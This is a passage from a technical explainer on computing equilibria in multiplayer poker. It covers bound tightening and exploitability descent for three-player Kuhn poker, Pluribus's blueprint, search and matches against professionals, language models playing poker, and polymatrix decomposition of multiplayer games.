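The difficulty came from unknowns other than the probabilities. One set measures how much a player would lose by being forced to use a given sequence. The solver had to let these losses range from zero to infinity, which made its estimates of products involving them useless. In *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) proved that the loss can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs, which is 6 in Kuhn poker (winning 4 or losing 2). He also proved that the remaining unknowns can't exceed 170 in size. With either bound or both, or with finer versions of them, the solver found an equilibrium of the full game in under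 17 seconds.

| Method | Version of three-player Kuhn poker | Time | Epsilon, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence form | Four cards, bad actions removed | 2.47 s | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Sequence form | Four cards | Unsolved after 24 h | |
| Sequence form with bounds | Four cards | 0.64 to 16.3 s | Below 10⁻¹² |
| Sequence form with bounds | Five cards | Unsolved after 8 h | |
| Logit method | Four cards, bad actions removed | 43 s | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
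| CFR, 100 million rounds | Four cards | | 0.0045 |

The logit method comes from Gambit, a standard software package for game theory. It starts with players who choose almost at random and gradually makes their choices more precise, following the path towards an equilibrium. It also handled the full four-card game in about two and a half minutes.

The running times with bounds are erratic. The solver was fastest with only the limit of 170, and adding the limit of 6 made it 25 times slower. Each time comes from a single run, and the times give little idea of how the method would do on other games. It failed when the game had one extra card. Ganzfried checked the answers numerically, without exact arithmetic, but that hardly matters for an epsilon of 10⁻¹².

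### Descending towards an equilibrium

*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* gives up the guarantee of finding an equilibrium in order to handle those larger decks. The method adds up how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone, a total that is zero only at an equilibrium, and tries to reduce it. In each iteration it computes every player's best response and uses these to find and make the small change in strategies that would reduce the total fastest. It then moves to the nearest valid strategies, because the change may have produced probabilities that don't add up to one.

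The method's epsilon is reliable because it is computed from best responses. But the method is not guaranteed to get near an equilibrium, because it can get stuck at a point where every small change makes the total worse.

On five-card Kuhn poker, 20,000 rounds of descent on the sum of the players' gains reduced epsilon, the largest of those gains, to 0.0016. Minimizing epsilon directly reached only 0.0236, because the player with the largest gain keeps changing, which gives the method less to follow. Basic CFR did extremely well for a few hundred rounds and then got significantly worse. With six cards, both CFR and fictitious play beat the descent method throughout. The best results came from running fictitious play for 1,000 rounds and refining its best profile by descent, which brought epsilon well below 0.0001.

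Newer versions of CFR do much better than the original version used in that comparison. Li and Huang ran variants of CFR on a version of three-player Leduc hold'em that is too large for the descent method, which needs stored payoffs. One variant, which gives less weight to old regrets and tries to predict the next ones, reached an epsilon of about one millionth. Li and Huang also derived an upper limit on epsilon, valid for any number of players, from totals the program already keeps during training. With this limit they can prove how close a run came to equilibrium, and pick the best of many runs, without computing best responses.

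### How far this is from hold'em

Each deal in three-player Kuhn poker leads to 25 positions in the game tree. Counting the deal itself, the game has 601 positions with four cards, 1,501 with five and 3,001 with six. The players face 72 decisions in the six-card game, compared with about 5 × 10¹⁷ in three-player limit hold'em. The tournament endgame has nearly a million decisions, but only because it consists of many very short hands.

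Researchers solved two-player limit hold'em, for practical purposes, in 2015. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, note that no multiplayer game of that size has been similarly solved. Programs for big poker games compute a rough strategy in advance, then recompute it during play for the part of the game they have reached. Theorems show how to do this safely with two players, but in three-player games Li and Huang found that recomputing noticeably increased epsilon, the most any player could gain by changing strategy alone, in 80% of cases in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc hold'em.

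Researchers proved a limit on how much worse a strategy can get when a program recomputes part of it. The program can calculate this limit from one best response per opponent within the recomputed part, and it keeps its old strategy if the limit is too high. In tests, this check blocked every harmful change, but it also blocked 59% of the standard recomputations in Kuhn poker. The calculation took 27 seconds in six-player Kuhn poker, compared with 170 minutes for the recomputation. The researchers tested the method only on Kuhn and Leduc poker.

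### Which equilibrium, and against whom

Even a perfect certificate of equilibrium doesn't determine which equilibrium to play. On the reduced Kuhn game, Ganzfried got different equilibria from the exact solver and the logit method. Bob never bluffs in the exact solver's equilibrium but sometimes does in the logit method's, and his bluffing moves about seven chips per thousand hands from Ann to Cat. Neither program selected its equilibrium for being better for any player.

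The exact solver's strategy also differs from the published family at decisions that never come up if everyone follows it. If Ann checks with the 3, Bob bets and Cat folds, Ann always folds in the solver's strategy but calls half the time in the published ones. This difference doesn't affect anyone's payoff in the solver's equilibrium, because Bob never bets there. It would matter against a real opponent who did bet, perhaps as a bluff, which might well happen.

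A tiny epsilon also doesn't protect Ann if Bob deviates, or if Bob and Cat work together. In the tournament endgame, Ganzfried and Sandholm suspected, but didn't prove, that the equilibrium might be unique and that colluding opponents couldn't hurt an all-in-or-fold player much, because her strategy leaves them few ways to respond. Their check computes a best response for one player at a time, so it would have to treat the two opponents as a team to test the collusion conjecture.

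## Pluribus at six-player no-limit hold'em

Six-player no-limit hold'em is far too large for the methods for proving how close a strategy is to equilibrium. Partly for that reason, and partly because of the equilibrium selection problem, which no other concept from game theory has convincingly solved, Brown and Sandholm gave up equilibrium as a goal for Pluribus and aimed for a program that consistently beats people, including the best professionals. Carnegie Mellon University, where Sandholm's laboratory wrote much of the code, said that Pluribus "dispenses with theoretical guarantees of success."

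Pluribus still uses methods from research on finding equilibria. Before play, a version of CFR computes a rough strategy for the whole game, called the **blueprint**, and Pluribus improves on it by searching during play.

### Making the game smaller

Each player starts every hand with $10,000, and the forced bets are $50 and $100. There are four betting rounds, as in limit hold'em, but a player can bet any whole number of dollars from $100 up to everything he has. Most of these choices are nearly the same. For example, betting $201 is much like betting $200. Simplifying a game by merging or dropping such choices is called **abstraction**.

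Pluribus considers between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision, most of them fractions of the pot. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that they picked the sizes by hand, after seeing which ones earlier versions of the program used. In the last two betting rounds of the blueprint, the first bet can only be half the pot, the whole pot or all the player's chips. Even with these limits, the blueprint has about 665 million possible action sequences, and training reached 414 million of them.

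The program also groups cards. Before any public cards appear, there are only 169 types of starting hand, because the suits are interchangeable, and the blueprint treats each type separately. The number of distinct situations grows to 1.3 million in the second betting round, 55 million in the third and 2.4 billion in the fourth. The blueprint sorts the situations in each of these later rounds into 200 buckets, so a second-round bucket holds about 6,400 situations on average.

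Pluribus groups similar hands into buckets and treats all the hands in a bucket as identical. A ten-high straight and a nine-high straight might share a bucket, although the difference sometimes decides who wins the pot. When playing against people, Pluribus therefore uses buckets only to plan for later betting rounds, and distinguishes every hand in the current round.

### Training the blueprint

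The original CFR goes through the whole game tree in every round of training. Pluribus uses **Monte Carlo CFR**, which samples parts of the tree instead. Six copies of the program play a hand, and one of them is the learner. The program then goes back to each of the learner's decisions, tries the other actions and plays out what would have followed, which it can do because it has the strategies of all six copies. If this leads to new decisions for the learner, it tries the alternatives there too. It then updates the learner's regrets, and another copy becomes the learner.

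Training starts with random play, so the earliest regrets are mostly noise, but in the original CFR they count as much as later ones. Pluribus discounts them by shrinking all the totals it has built up every ten minutes for the first 400 minutes. It multiplies the totals by 1/2 the first time, 2/3 the second, 3/4 the third, and so on up to 40/41. As a result, the first ten minutes end up with 1/41 of their original weight, the next ten with 2/41, and so on. In tests on parts of two-player no-limit hold'em, this method made training about three times as fast. The discounting stops after 400 minutes because it takes time and no longer helps much.

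In 95% of training rounds after the first 200 minutes, the program also skips actions with extremely bad regret totals. It tries every action in the other 5%, so one that has become good can return. Skipping saves time and makes the buckets more useful, because good six-player strategy means folding most hands early. Most of the 6,400 situations in a bucket therefore rarely come up, and the bucket's strategy can fit the ones that do.

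Gibson had argued that with three or more players there is little theoretical reason to play the average strategy from all training iterations, and Brown and Sandholm agree. They kept a running average only for the first betting round. For later rounds they saved the current strategy every 200 minutes and averaged those snapshots, which nearly halved the memory needed.

Training Pluribus took 8 days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. Brown and Sandholm's Libratus, which beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, needed over 15 million core-hours according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), or about 1,200 times as many.

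Pluribus's training supported one piece of common poker advice and contradicted another. Players advise against "limping" (entering the pot by just calling the big blind). Pluribus tried limping early in training but gradually dropped it, except when it was in the small blind. Players also advise against "donk betting" (starting a betting round with a bet after ending the previous one with a call), but Pluribus does this much more often than professionals do.

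### Why ordinary lookahead fails when information is hidden

Pluribus normally plays the first betting round from the blueprint. In later rounds, it always searches for a better strategy for its current situation.

A chess program looks some number of moves ahead and estimates the value of each position it reaches. Brown and Sandholm use Rock-Paper-Scissors to show why this fails with hidden information. Suppose Ann secretly writes down her choice before Bob announces his, and her program looks one move ahead. It values the positions after Rock, Paper and Scissors on the assumption that Bob will play his equilibrium strategy, which is to choose evenly at random. All three positions are then worth zero, so the program may rate always playing Rock as highly as any other strategy.

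It would be if Bob kept choosing at random, but he can switch to Paper, and then Ann loses a dollar every round. The position after Rock has no fixed value because its value depends on how often Ann plays Rock and how Bob responds.

Earlier poker programs got around this in two ways. DeepStack, which also beat professionals at the two-player game, made the value of a position depend on how likely each player was to hold each hand, which required solving a huge number of smaller games in advance. Libratus only searched when it could look ahead to the end of the hand, usually from the third betting round on. Both methods need much more computation with each extra player. Facebook AI (2019), which employed Brown and paid the professionals, says that earlier techniques could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing power.

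### Four ways to play the rest of the hand

Pluribus instead lets the players change their strategies at the edge of the lookahead. Each player still in the hand chooses among four **continuation strategies** for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the others are a version that folds more, a version that calls more and a version that raises more. To make the version that folds more, the program multiplies every folding probability in the blueprint by five and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A player who would have folded 20% of the time, called 60% and raised 20% now folds 56%, calls 33% and raises 11%.

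Each player chooses among the four continuation strategies without seeing the others' choices, and may mix them. CFR treats this choice as one more action in the game. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, this would be like letting Bob choose whether to favour Rock, Paper or Scissors after Ann has chosen. Always playing Rock would then look bad for Ann, because Bob would favour Paper, and her best plan would be to mix evenly.

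In an earlier two-player version of this method, only the opponent could choose a continuation strategy. That gave the opponent too much power, so the program played too defensively. In Pluribus, the searching player can choose one too.

Pluribus's lookahead stops before the end of the hand mainly when three or more players reach the second betting round. In that case, it stops at the start of the third round or just after the second raise, whichever comes first. In the later rounds, and whenever only two players reach the second round, Pluribus looks ahead to the end of the hand, as Libratus did. Brown and Sandholm still call the limited lookahead the most important improvement in the program, and estimate that it cut the time and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

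### Planning for every hand it could hold

How well a bet works depends on which other hands the player would bet. If Ann bets only when she has the best possible hand, her opponents can fold every time she bets, so she wins very little with her best hands.

Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could have, not just the one it holds. Two cards from a deck of 52 make 1,326 combinations. For each player, including itself, the program keeps a probability for each combination, as judged by an observer who sees only the bets. It updates these probabilities after each betting round. If its strategy always raises with a pair of aces but raises only a quarter of the time with a pair of fives, a raise makes aces four times as likely relative to fives as they were before. The search finds a strategy for all the hands together, with enough bluffs to make the strong bets profitable.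 The program then looks up its actual hand and chooses an action at random, using the strategy's probabilities for that hand.

Pluribus can't see its opponents' strategies, so it assumes they have played as it would have in their place. Poker researchers call this **unsafe search**, because nobody has proved that it performs well even with two players, and in some cases it leads to strategies that opponents can easily exploit. Safer methods exist for two players, but Brown and Sandholm write that these win less in practice. Li and Huang later found the problem in three-player Kuhn poker, a small game in which recomputing a strategy often increased epsilon.

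To reduce the danger, each search starts from the beginning of the current betting round, not from the latest bet. This allows for opponents having changed their strategies at any point in the round. If an opponent bets an amount the program had not included in the game, the program adds it and searches again. In the first round, it usually treats the bet as one of the sizes already included.

A search takes between 1 and 33 seconds on two processors. Against copies of itself, Pluribus averages 20 seconds a hand, about half as long as professionals usually take.

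### The matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats, both against players who had each won more than $1 million at poker.

In one format, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. The professionals knew which player was the program but knew each other only by aliases, which stayed the same throughout so that they could learn one another's habits. They usually played four tables at once, with no time limit. The researchers asked them not to collude, use software assistance, try to identify the other participants, or mention the experiment to anyone while it was running. The professionals shared $50,000. A player who broke even earned $1 a hand, and the rate ranged from $0.40 to $1.60 depending on results.

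In the other format, one professional played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series of Poker Main Event in 2000, and Darren Elias, who has four World Poker Tour titles, each played a match like this for $2,000, and the one who did better got another $2,000. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best player of this form of poker, played the same match after Brown and Sandholm had finished their paper, and Facebook AI published his result.

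The table gives Pluribus's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Opponents | Hands | Average win | Standard error | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Ferguson and Elias, one at a time | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |
| Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | |

Winning 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand is worth $4.80 a hand at these stakes. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put a strong professional's usual win rate at around 50 thousandths, and professionals normally have some weak players at the table.

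When five copies of Pluribus play one person, only that person deviates from the program's strategies, as in the definition of an approximate equilibrium. If Elias had won steadily, that would have shown the strategies were not close to an equilibrium. When Pluribus plays five people, none of them is following its strategies, so even playing an exact equilibrium would not guarantee that it avoids losing on average.

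### Taking out the luck

Luck can easily hide a difference in skill over 10,000 hands of no-limit poker, so Brown and Sandholm used a method called AIVAT to remove some of the luck from the scores.

Suppose Pluribus calls three quarters of the time in some situation and raises a quarter of the time. If calling is worth roughly 2 big blinds and raising roughly 6, the weighted average is 3. If Pluribus raises and wins 10, AIVAT subtracts the estimated 6 for raising and adds the average of 3, for a score of 7. If Pluribus calls, AIVAT subtracts 2 and adds 3. The corrections are −3 a quarter of the time and +1 three quarters of the time, so they average zero. With bad estimates they would still average zero but remove less luck.

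AIVAT makes the same correction for the cards. It also averages over every hand Pluribus could have held, which is possible because Pluribus has a plan for each one. It cannot correct for the professionals' decisions, because nobody knows how likely they were to do something else. In the matches against five copies, a sixth copy replayed each hand in the professional's seat, and the researchers subtracted its result from the professional's.

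AIVAT reduces the variance by a factor of about nine, which cuts the standard error to about a third. Without it, the standard error in the match against five professionals would have been around 75, larger than the win.

In *Playing the Player*, a company white paper about a rival program, Paterson and Sanders (2025) object that Pluribus lost money in the hands Brown and Sandholm published, and that the claim of a win depends on the AIVAT correction. Brown and Sandholm's own figures are consistent with this. Their paper lists a result for each of the thirteen professionals after a lighter correction, which removes only the value of everyone's private cards. Weighted by the number of hands each person played, these results add up to a loss for Pluribus of about 73 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

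Pluribus could have been a winning player despite this loss. Judging by the professional who played the most hands, the standard error for Pluribus's seat after the lighter correction would be about 80. A result of −73 is therefore less than one standard error below zero and about one and a half below 48. In Paterson and Sanders' own trial, results from different stretches of 10,000 hands varied by up to 180.

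The AIVAT score starts from the chips that Pluribus actually won or lost, so they are wrong to describe it as a measure of how closely Pluribus followed a perfect version of its own strategy. They are right, though, that AIVAT is the basis for the claim that Pluribus beat a table of five professionals.

### How strong the evidence is

The p-values come from one-tailed tests, so each is the probability that a program that only breaks even would score at least this well by luck. Against the five professionals, that probability is 2.8%. A two-tailed test would also count equally large losses, doubling the figure to 5.6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The one-tailed test is reasonable because the question was whether Pluribus was better than the professionals, but the win rate is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 97.

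The matches against five copies provide somewhat stronger evidence, since their result would also pass a two-tailed test. Loeliger's result lowers the average win from 32 to 23, but it is more precise than the other two, so it doesn't weaken the evidence much. It suggests that the very best players, or at least Loeliger, were close to Pluribus's level.

The professionals played 13 more hands than planned against the single copy of Pluribus, and Brown and Sandholm excluded those hands. Including them would have raised the average win from 47.7 to 50.9, so a few hands can change the average this much even after AIVAT.

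The results for individual professionals in that match are too noisy to be very informative. The one who played most won 142 per hand, with a standard error of 86, and the one who played least lost 493, with a standard error of 515. AIVAT can't help much here, since most of the hands a person plays barely involve Pluribus.

Together, the results from the two formats make it likely that Pluribus was better than most of the professionals it played, but they give only a rough idea of how much better.

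### What the matches did not test

**Colluding opponents.** The rules forbade the professionals to work together, as poker rules do. In three-player Kuhn poker, one player can move money from a second player to a third without losing any of their own. Nobody knows how much two or more cooperating professionals could win from Pluribus. The copies of Pluribus could not collude on purpose, because they didn't know who was in the other seats and didn't adapt to them. Facebook AI notes that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate and collude, and that Pluribus's approach may not succeed in every game with several players.

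Pluribus never adjusts its strategy to its opponents, so anyone who found a weakness could exploit it repeatedly. Its win rate stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the professionals found none. But the busiest of them played only 9,121 hands, without software to analyse the program's play. In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, people learned to beat programs that had defeated top players once they had more experience against them. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this happened because those programs' methods were not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, but Pluribus's method has no such guarantee with six players either. Brown and Sandholm didn't release Pluribus's code, because people play poker for money, so outsiders can't practise against it.

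Nobody has calculated Pluribus's epsilon, the most any player could gain by deviating from its strategy while the others keep to it. That would require computing each player's best response in the full game, against a strategy that Pluribus recomputes during play. Three professionals each failed to profit against five copies of Pluribus, but a person looking for weaknesses over 5,000 hands may come nowhere near a best response.

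*Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper about Liar's Poker, another bluffing game, points out that most hold'em players fold in the first betting round, often leaving only two. The paper concludes that it is unclear how strong programs like Pluribus are when several players stay in throughout.

Brown and Sandholm also did not measure how much each part of the program contributed to its success. Luck affects results in no-limit poker so much that testing each part separately against people would have cost too much.

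### Multiplayer poker programs since 2019

Researchers have not published another similar test against top professionals at a full table. *Learning to Play*, an October 2026 survey of games and machine learning, still cites Pluribus as the main result for multiplayer poker.

Much of the later work is commercial. GTO Wizard sells training software for poker players, and its program computes strategies during play by combining equilibrium-finding methods with deep learning. Provost and colleagues, who work there, say that it can play with two or more players, with different stack sizes and in tournaments. Their published results are all for two players, though they plan to add tests with more. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot, which had won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 0.194 big blinds per hand over 150,000 hands.

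GTO Wizard's tool for solving multiplayer hands covers up to nine players before the first public cards appear. In *Ultra multiway tool needs to allow for overcalls*, a discussion on the company's feedback board, a customer complains that the tool leaves out common situations in which several players call. A reply explains that it can simulate at most three players after those cards appear. This is a minor source, but it suggests that the computation required for extra players still limits commercial solvers.

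Paterson and Sanders took the opposite approach to Pluribus with Patrick, a program that uses rules and statistics to find and exploit other players' habits. In early 2023 it played 64,267 hands online against 7,159 people, at tables where the big blind was two cents. It won 138 thousandths of a big blind per hand before the site's fees and 30 after them, while the average player lost 130 after fees. The result is not comparable to that of Pluribus, which played much stronger opponents, all professionals. It is still one of the few published trials of a program against people at multiplayer tables.

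General-purpose language models have also started playing poker without special training, and they have improved quickly at the two-player game. Against GTO Wizard's program, Provost and colleagues found that GPT-4 lost 1,362 thousandths of a big blind per hand and GPT-5.3 lost 160. A player who always folded lost 646. Li and colleagues then gave models detailed advice written by expert players, with a separate program selecting the advice for each situation, and GPT-5.5's losses fell from 132 to 57. These results date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better.

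At full tables, language models have mostly played each other. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that nine of them played no-limit hold'em on PokerBattle.ai for five days in October 2025, and that OpenAI's o3 won the most, $36,691. According to tbreak, they played 3,799 hands with a $20 big blind and $100,000 starting stacks. o3 therefore won about 1,800 big blinds when each player started with 5,000, so a single huge pot could account for its whole profit. Both outlets report that many of the models struggled to bluff and to use their position at the table.

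Larger experiments followed in 2026. *Poker Arena* ran seven models through 50 sessions of 1,000 hands and scored them on nine skills, such as bet sizing. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* studied risk-taking at tables of six models, each with 100 big blinds, the same stack as in the Pluribus matches. Softmax, a site where AI programs compete, also includes six-player no-limit hold'em, but it computes exact exploitability only for Kuhn and Leduc poker, which are small enough to solve.

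## Why poker may be a favourable case: games that nearly split into two-player contests

Pluribus beat professionals, and CFR programs won three-player competitions, although no theorem guarantees that their strategies will do well against unfamiliar opponents. MacQueen and Wright suggest that poker with several players, when played well, may behave almost like a set of separate two-player contests. This could explain the results, because an equilibrium strategy is safe in a two-player zero-sum contest and some of that safety might carry over.

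### Games made of pairs

In a **polymatrix game**, each player's payoff is the sum of separate contests with each of the other players. For example, Ann plays one contest against Bob and another against Cat, and she must use the same strategy in both. The game is **constant-sum** if everyone's payoffs always add up to the same total. Cai, Candogan and colleagues prove in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that the contests in such a game can be rewritten so that each pair's payoffs also have a constant sum, without changing any player's total payoff.

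They also prove that linear programming finds an equilibrium of such a game, however many players there are. Suppose the payoffs add up to zero. The program looks for a mixed strategy for each player, and a number for each player that is at least as large as what any of her actions would earn against the others' strategies. It minimizes the sum of these numbers. Each number is at least what the player earns, so the sum can't be below zero. It is zero exactly when every player is playing a best response, so the strategies form an equilibrium.

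This works because Ann's expected payoff from an action is the sum of one term that depends on Bob's probabilities and another that depends on Cat's. In most three-player games it depends on products of their probabilities, which make exact equilibria so hard to compute.

The same property removes the problem with CFR's average strategies, which lose any tendency of Bob and Cat to bluff in the same training rounds. If Ann plays a separate contest against each of them, her expected winnings don't depend on whether their bluffs coincide. The players' average strategies therefore form a true equilibrium, as they do with two players.

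### An equilibrium that leaves a player exposed

Other properties of two-player games don't carry over. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, Ann always shows Heads, while Bob and Cat each choose Heads or Tails. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if their coins match and pays him a dollar if they don't. Bob likewise wins a dollar from Cat if their coins match and pays her a dollar if they don't. If Cat shows Heads, Bob breaks even whatever he does. If he shows Tails, Ann loses a dollar and Cat wins one. If he tosses his coin, everyone averages zero. Both of these choices give an equilibrium, so Bob can move money from Ann to Cat at no cost to himself, as he can in three-player Kuhn poker. Cat's safest strategy is to toss her coin, but she doesn't do so in any equilibrium.

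MacQueen and Wright use a game called Offense-Defense to show how badly this can go. Ann can relax or defend. Bob and Cat can each attack Ann or attack each other. A successful attack wins b from the victim. Attacks on Ann succeed only if she relaxes, and attacks between Bob and Cat succeed only if the victim is busy attacking Ann. If Ann relaxes, the payoffs are:

| What Bob and Cat do | Ann | Bob | Cat |
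|---|---|---|---|
| They attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob attacks Ann, Cat attacks Bob | −b | 0 | b |
| Both attack Ann | −2b | b | b |

The first row is an equilibrium. If Bob alone turned on Ann, he would win b from her and lose b to Cat, so he is indifferent between attacking her and not. If Bob and Cat both turn on Ann, she loses 2b. Defending has no downside in this game and would have guaranteed her 0, but in equilibrium she has no reason to prefer it, because relaxing also earns 0 as long as nobody attacks her.

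### Two measurements and a bound

MacQueen and Wright define the **vulnerability** of Ann's strategy as the most her average payoff can fall when the other players switch from the strategies they trained with to others in a given set. That set could include every strategy or only those that similar programs would play. In Offense-Defense, Ann's vulnerability is 2b when the others can switch to any strategy.

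Ann is exposed because only the threat from Cat keeps Bob from attacking. In his contest with Ann alone, he would gain b by attacking. A set of strategies has **subgame stability** of gamma if, in each pairwise contest taken by itself, no player could gain more than gamma by changing strategy. The Offense-Defense equilibrium has a gamma of b.

This limits Ann's vulnerability. Each contest has a constant sum, so if Bob can gain at most gamma from Ann by changing strategy, she can lose at most gamma to him. The same is true of Cat. With n players, Ann has n − 1 opponents, so she can lose at most (n − 1) × gamma in total. Coordinating doesn't help the others, because Ann's total is the sum of her results in each contest.

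Few games split up exactly. Let delta be the largest difference between any player's payoff in the real game and in the closest constant-sum polymatrix game. Switching from one game to the other can then misstate Ann's payoff by delta before the others change strategy and by delta again afterwards. This gives the full bound:

vulnerability ≤ (n − 1) × gamma + 2 × delta

In Offense-Defense, gamma is b and delta is 0, so the bound is 2b, which is exactly what Ann can lose. For a three-player game with gamma 0.01 and delta 0.005, the bound would be 0.03.

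MacQueen's master's thesis, *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), shows that if every player takes a strategy from a different run of self-play, the same expression limits how much anyone can gain by switching to a best response. A game with small delta and gamma would therefore have only a mild equilibrium selection problem.

### Poker splits only if people play sensibly

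A simple way to check whether a game splits is to see whether a change in Cat's strategy affects Ann by the same amount whatever Bob does. This must be true if Ann's payoff is the sum of a contest with Bob and a contest with Cat.

The majority game, in which each player picks 0 or 1 and the odd one out pays the other two, fails this check badly. Suppose Ann picks 0. If Bob also picks 0, Cat's switch from 0 to 1 raises Ann's payoff from 0 to 1/2. If Bob picks 1, the same switch lowers it from 1/2 to −1, so the two effects differ by 2. Even spread evenly over the four payoffs, that error leaves each off by 1/2, so delta is at least 1/2.

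MacQueen and Wright's example is a simplified poker game called Bad Card. Three players put money into a pot, and a dealer gives one of them a bad card and the other two good ones. The player with the bad card can fold or call. If she folds, everyone gets their money back. If she calls, the other two each decide whether to fold or call.

Suppose Ann has the bad card and calls. She wins b if both of the others fold and loses b if either calls. Cat's decision changes Ann's payoff by 2b if Bob folds but doesn't affect it if Bob calls, so the game doesn't split into pairwise contests.

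But nobody should ever fold a good card in this game, since calling is sure to win. If the players never make that mistake, Ann always loses b when she calls, and the rest of the game splits exactly. Under the conditions Gibson identified, CFR stops making moves like this during training, so the part of a game its strategies use may be much closer to a set of pairwise contests than the whole game is.

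Three-player Kuhn poker has the same feature. In MacQueen's proof, Ann bets every hand, Bob either always calls or always folds, and Cat either always folds or calls exactly when Bob does. If Bob folds, Ann wins two chips under either of Cat's plans. (MacQueen gives one chip instead of two, but this doesn't affect the result.) If Bob calls, Ann averages half a chip when Cat always folds and zero when Cat calls too. Cat's choice of plan therefore changes Ann's average by half a chip when Bob calls and by nothing when he folds, so delta is at least 0.125 chips.

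The theoretical limit on vulnerability is too large to be useful. With three players it would be at least 0.25 chips a hand, while Ann's average loss at equilibrium is only 0.02 to 0.03. The theory also limits how far self-play ends up from an equilibrium, at 2(n + 1) × delta, which here is one chip or more. In practice, CFR gets within 0.0045 chips.

### The experiments on Kuhn and Leduc poker

MacQueen and Wright therefore measured delta and gamma only for strategies that self-play produces. They tested mainly on three-player Leduc hold'em, which has 25,800 decisions, compared with 48 in Kuhn poker. Each player antes one chip, and bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second.

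They first ran CFR+, the faster variant of CFR, 900 times for 1,000 rounds each. CFR+ always produces the same strategies from the same starting point, so they started each run with slightly different random regrets. They divided the runs into 30 batches of 30. Within a batch, each player's strategy can come from any of the 30 runs, which makes 27,000 possible match-ups.

For each batch, a second program constructed three two-player games, one for each pair of players. Each game has the same cards and bets as Leduc, but the third player's decisions are random. The program started with every payoff in these games at zero and adjusted the payoffs step by step. It aimed to make the three games' payoffs add up to the real payoffs in all the match-ups, which makes delta small, and to ensure that no player could gain by deviating within a single game, which makes gamma small.

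Finally, the researchers played the strategies in each batch against each other to find out how much anyone could actually lose. MacQueen did the same for Kuhn poker, using ordinary CFR. All amounts are in antes per hand:

| | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, average | 0.0037 | 0.009 |
| Delta, largest | 0.0044 | 0.021 |
| Gamma, average | 0.00015 | 0.004 |
| Gamma, largest | 0.00025 | 0.009 |
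| Bound divided by measured loss, average | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Bound divided by measured loss, range | 1.06 to 1.92 | 1.89 to 3.05 |

In Leduc, the average values give a bound of 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026 antes a hand, and the measured loss was around 0.01. The best seat earns about 0.44, so a player who trained separately from the other two lost very little. In Kuhn poker, delta near the trained strategies was about one-thirtieth of the minimum for the whole game.

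### A game where self-play fails

If the explanation is right, games where separately trained programs play badly together should have larger values of delta or gamma. MacQueen and Wright tested this on a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints.

In this three-player game, chance picks A or B, and only the first player sees which. She gives one of two signals, and the other two players then each guess the letter. Everyone gets 1 if both guesses are right and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either letter, and different runs of CFR settled on different codes. Players from the same run always scored 1, but players from runs with opposite codes could score 0, so vulnerability was about 1.

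The decomposition gave a delta of 0.5 and a gamma of about 0, so the bound was also 1. (The main text of the paper describes both numbers as much higher than in Leduc, but according to the appendix only delta was.)

This result is less informative than it looks, because any game with these payoffs would have a delta of at least 0.5, whether or not it involved a code. The three payoffs add up to 3 when the players succeed and to 0 when they fail, so no constant-sum game can come closer than 0.5 to every player's payoff. The majority game is a better comparison because it is zero-sum, like poker. If Ann learned in self-play to pick 0 and then meets two players who learned to pick 1, her payoff drops from 0 to −1. Delta is at least 0.5 in this game, so the bound is at least 1, and the theory correctly gives no assurance that self-play is safe.

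### What the Leduc numbers can show

The measured bound only covers opponents trained in nearly the same way. The runs in a batch used the same algorithm and differed only in their starting regrets, which were random numbers between 0 and 0.001. In a typical Leduc batch, the two most different sets of strategies differed by 0.22 in how often each possible hand would occur, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The most varied batch also had the greatest vulnerability. A person, or a program built on other principles, might play quite differently from all of these strategies.

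In Kuhn poker, the sampled batches evidently did not include the full range of known equilibria. Bob can cost Ann up to 1/96 of a chip a hand, or about 0.0104, by choosing a different equilibrium strategy, but the largest delta and gamma that MacQueen found for the game imply a bound of at most 0.0093. The theorem still holds, because it applies only to the strategies in the batch.

A good fit can also be trivial. If each pairwise contest has a fixed payoff whatever the players do, nobody can gain by deviating, so gamma is zero. Delta is then half the difference between a player's best and worst results in the match-ups. The program found this kind of solution for the toy Hanabi game, where it set every payoff to 0.5.

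The contests it found for Leduc were not like this, since their gamma was above zero. But the trivial solution means that delta and gamma can be small in any game in which the sampled strategies earn about the same against each other as they did in training, whether or not the game resembles a set of pairwise contests. MacQueen and Wright don't compare their contests with the trivial ones, so the experiment is good evidence that one can safely mix CFR strategies in Leduc, but weak evidence about the reason. A small delta for the whole game would be much stronger evidence, because fixed payoffs can't match a game in which players can win or lose large pots, but at least in Kuhn poker that delta is not small.

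### The conjecture about hold'em

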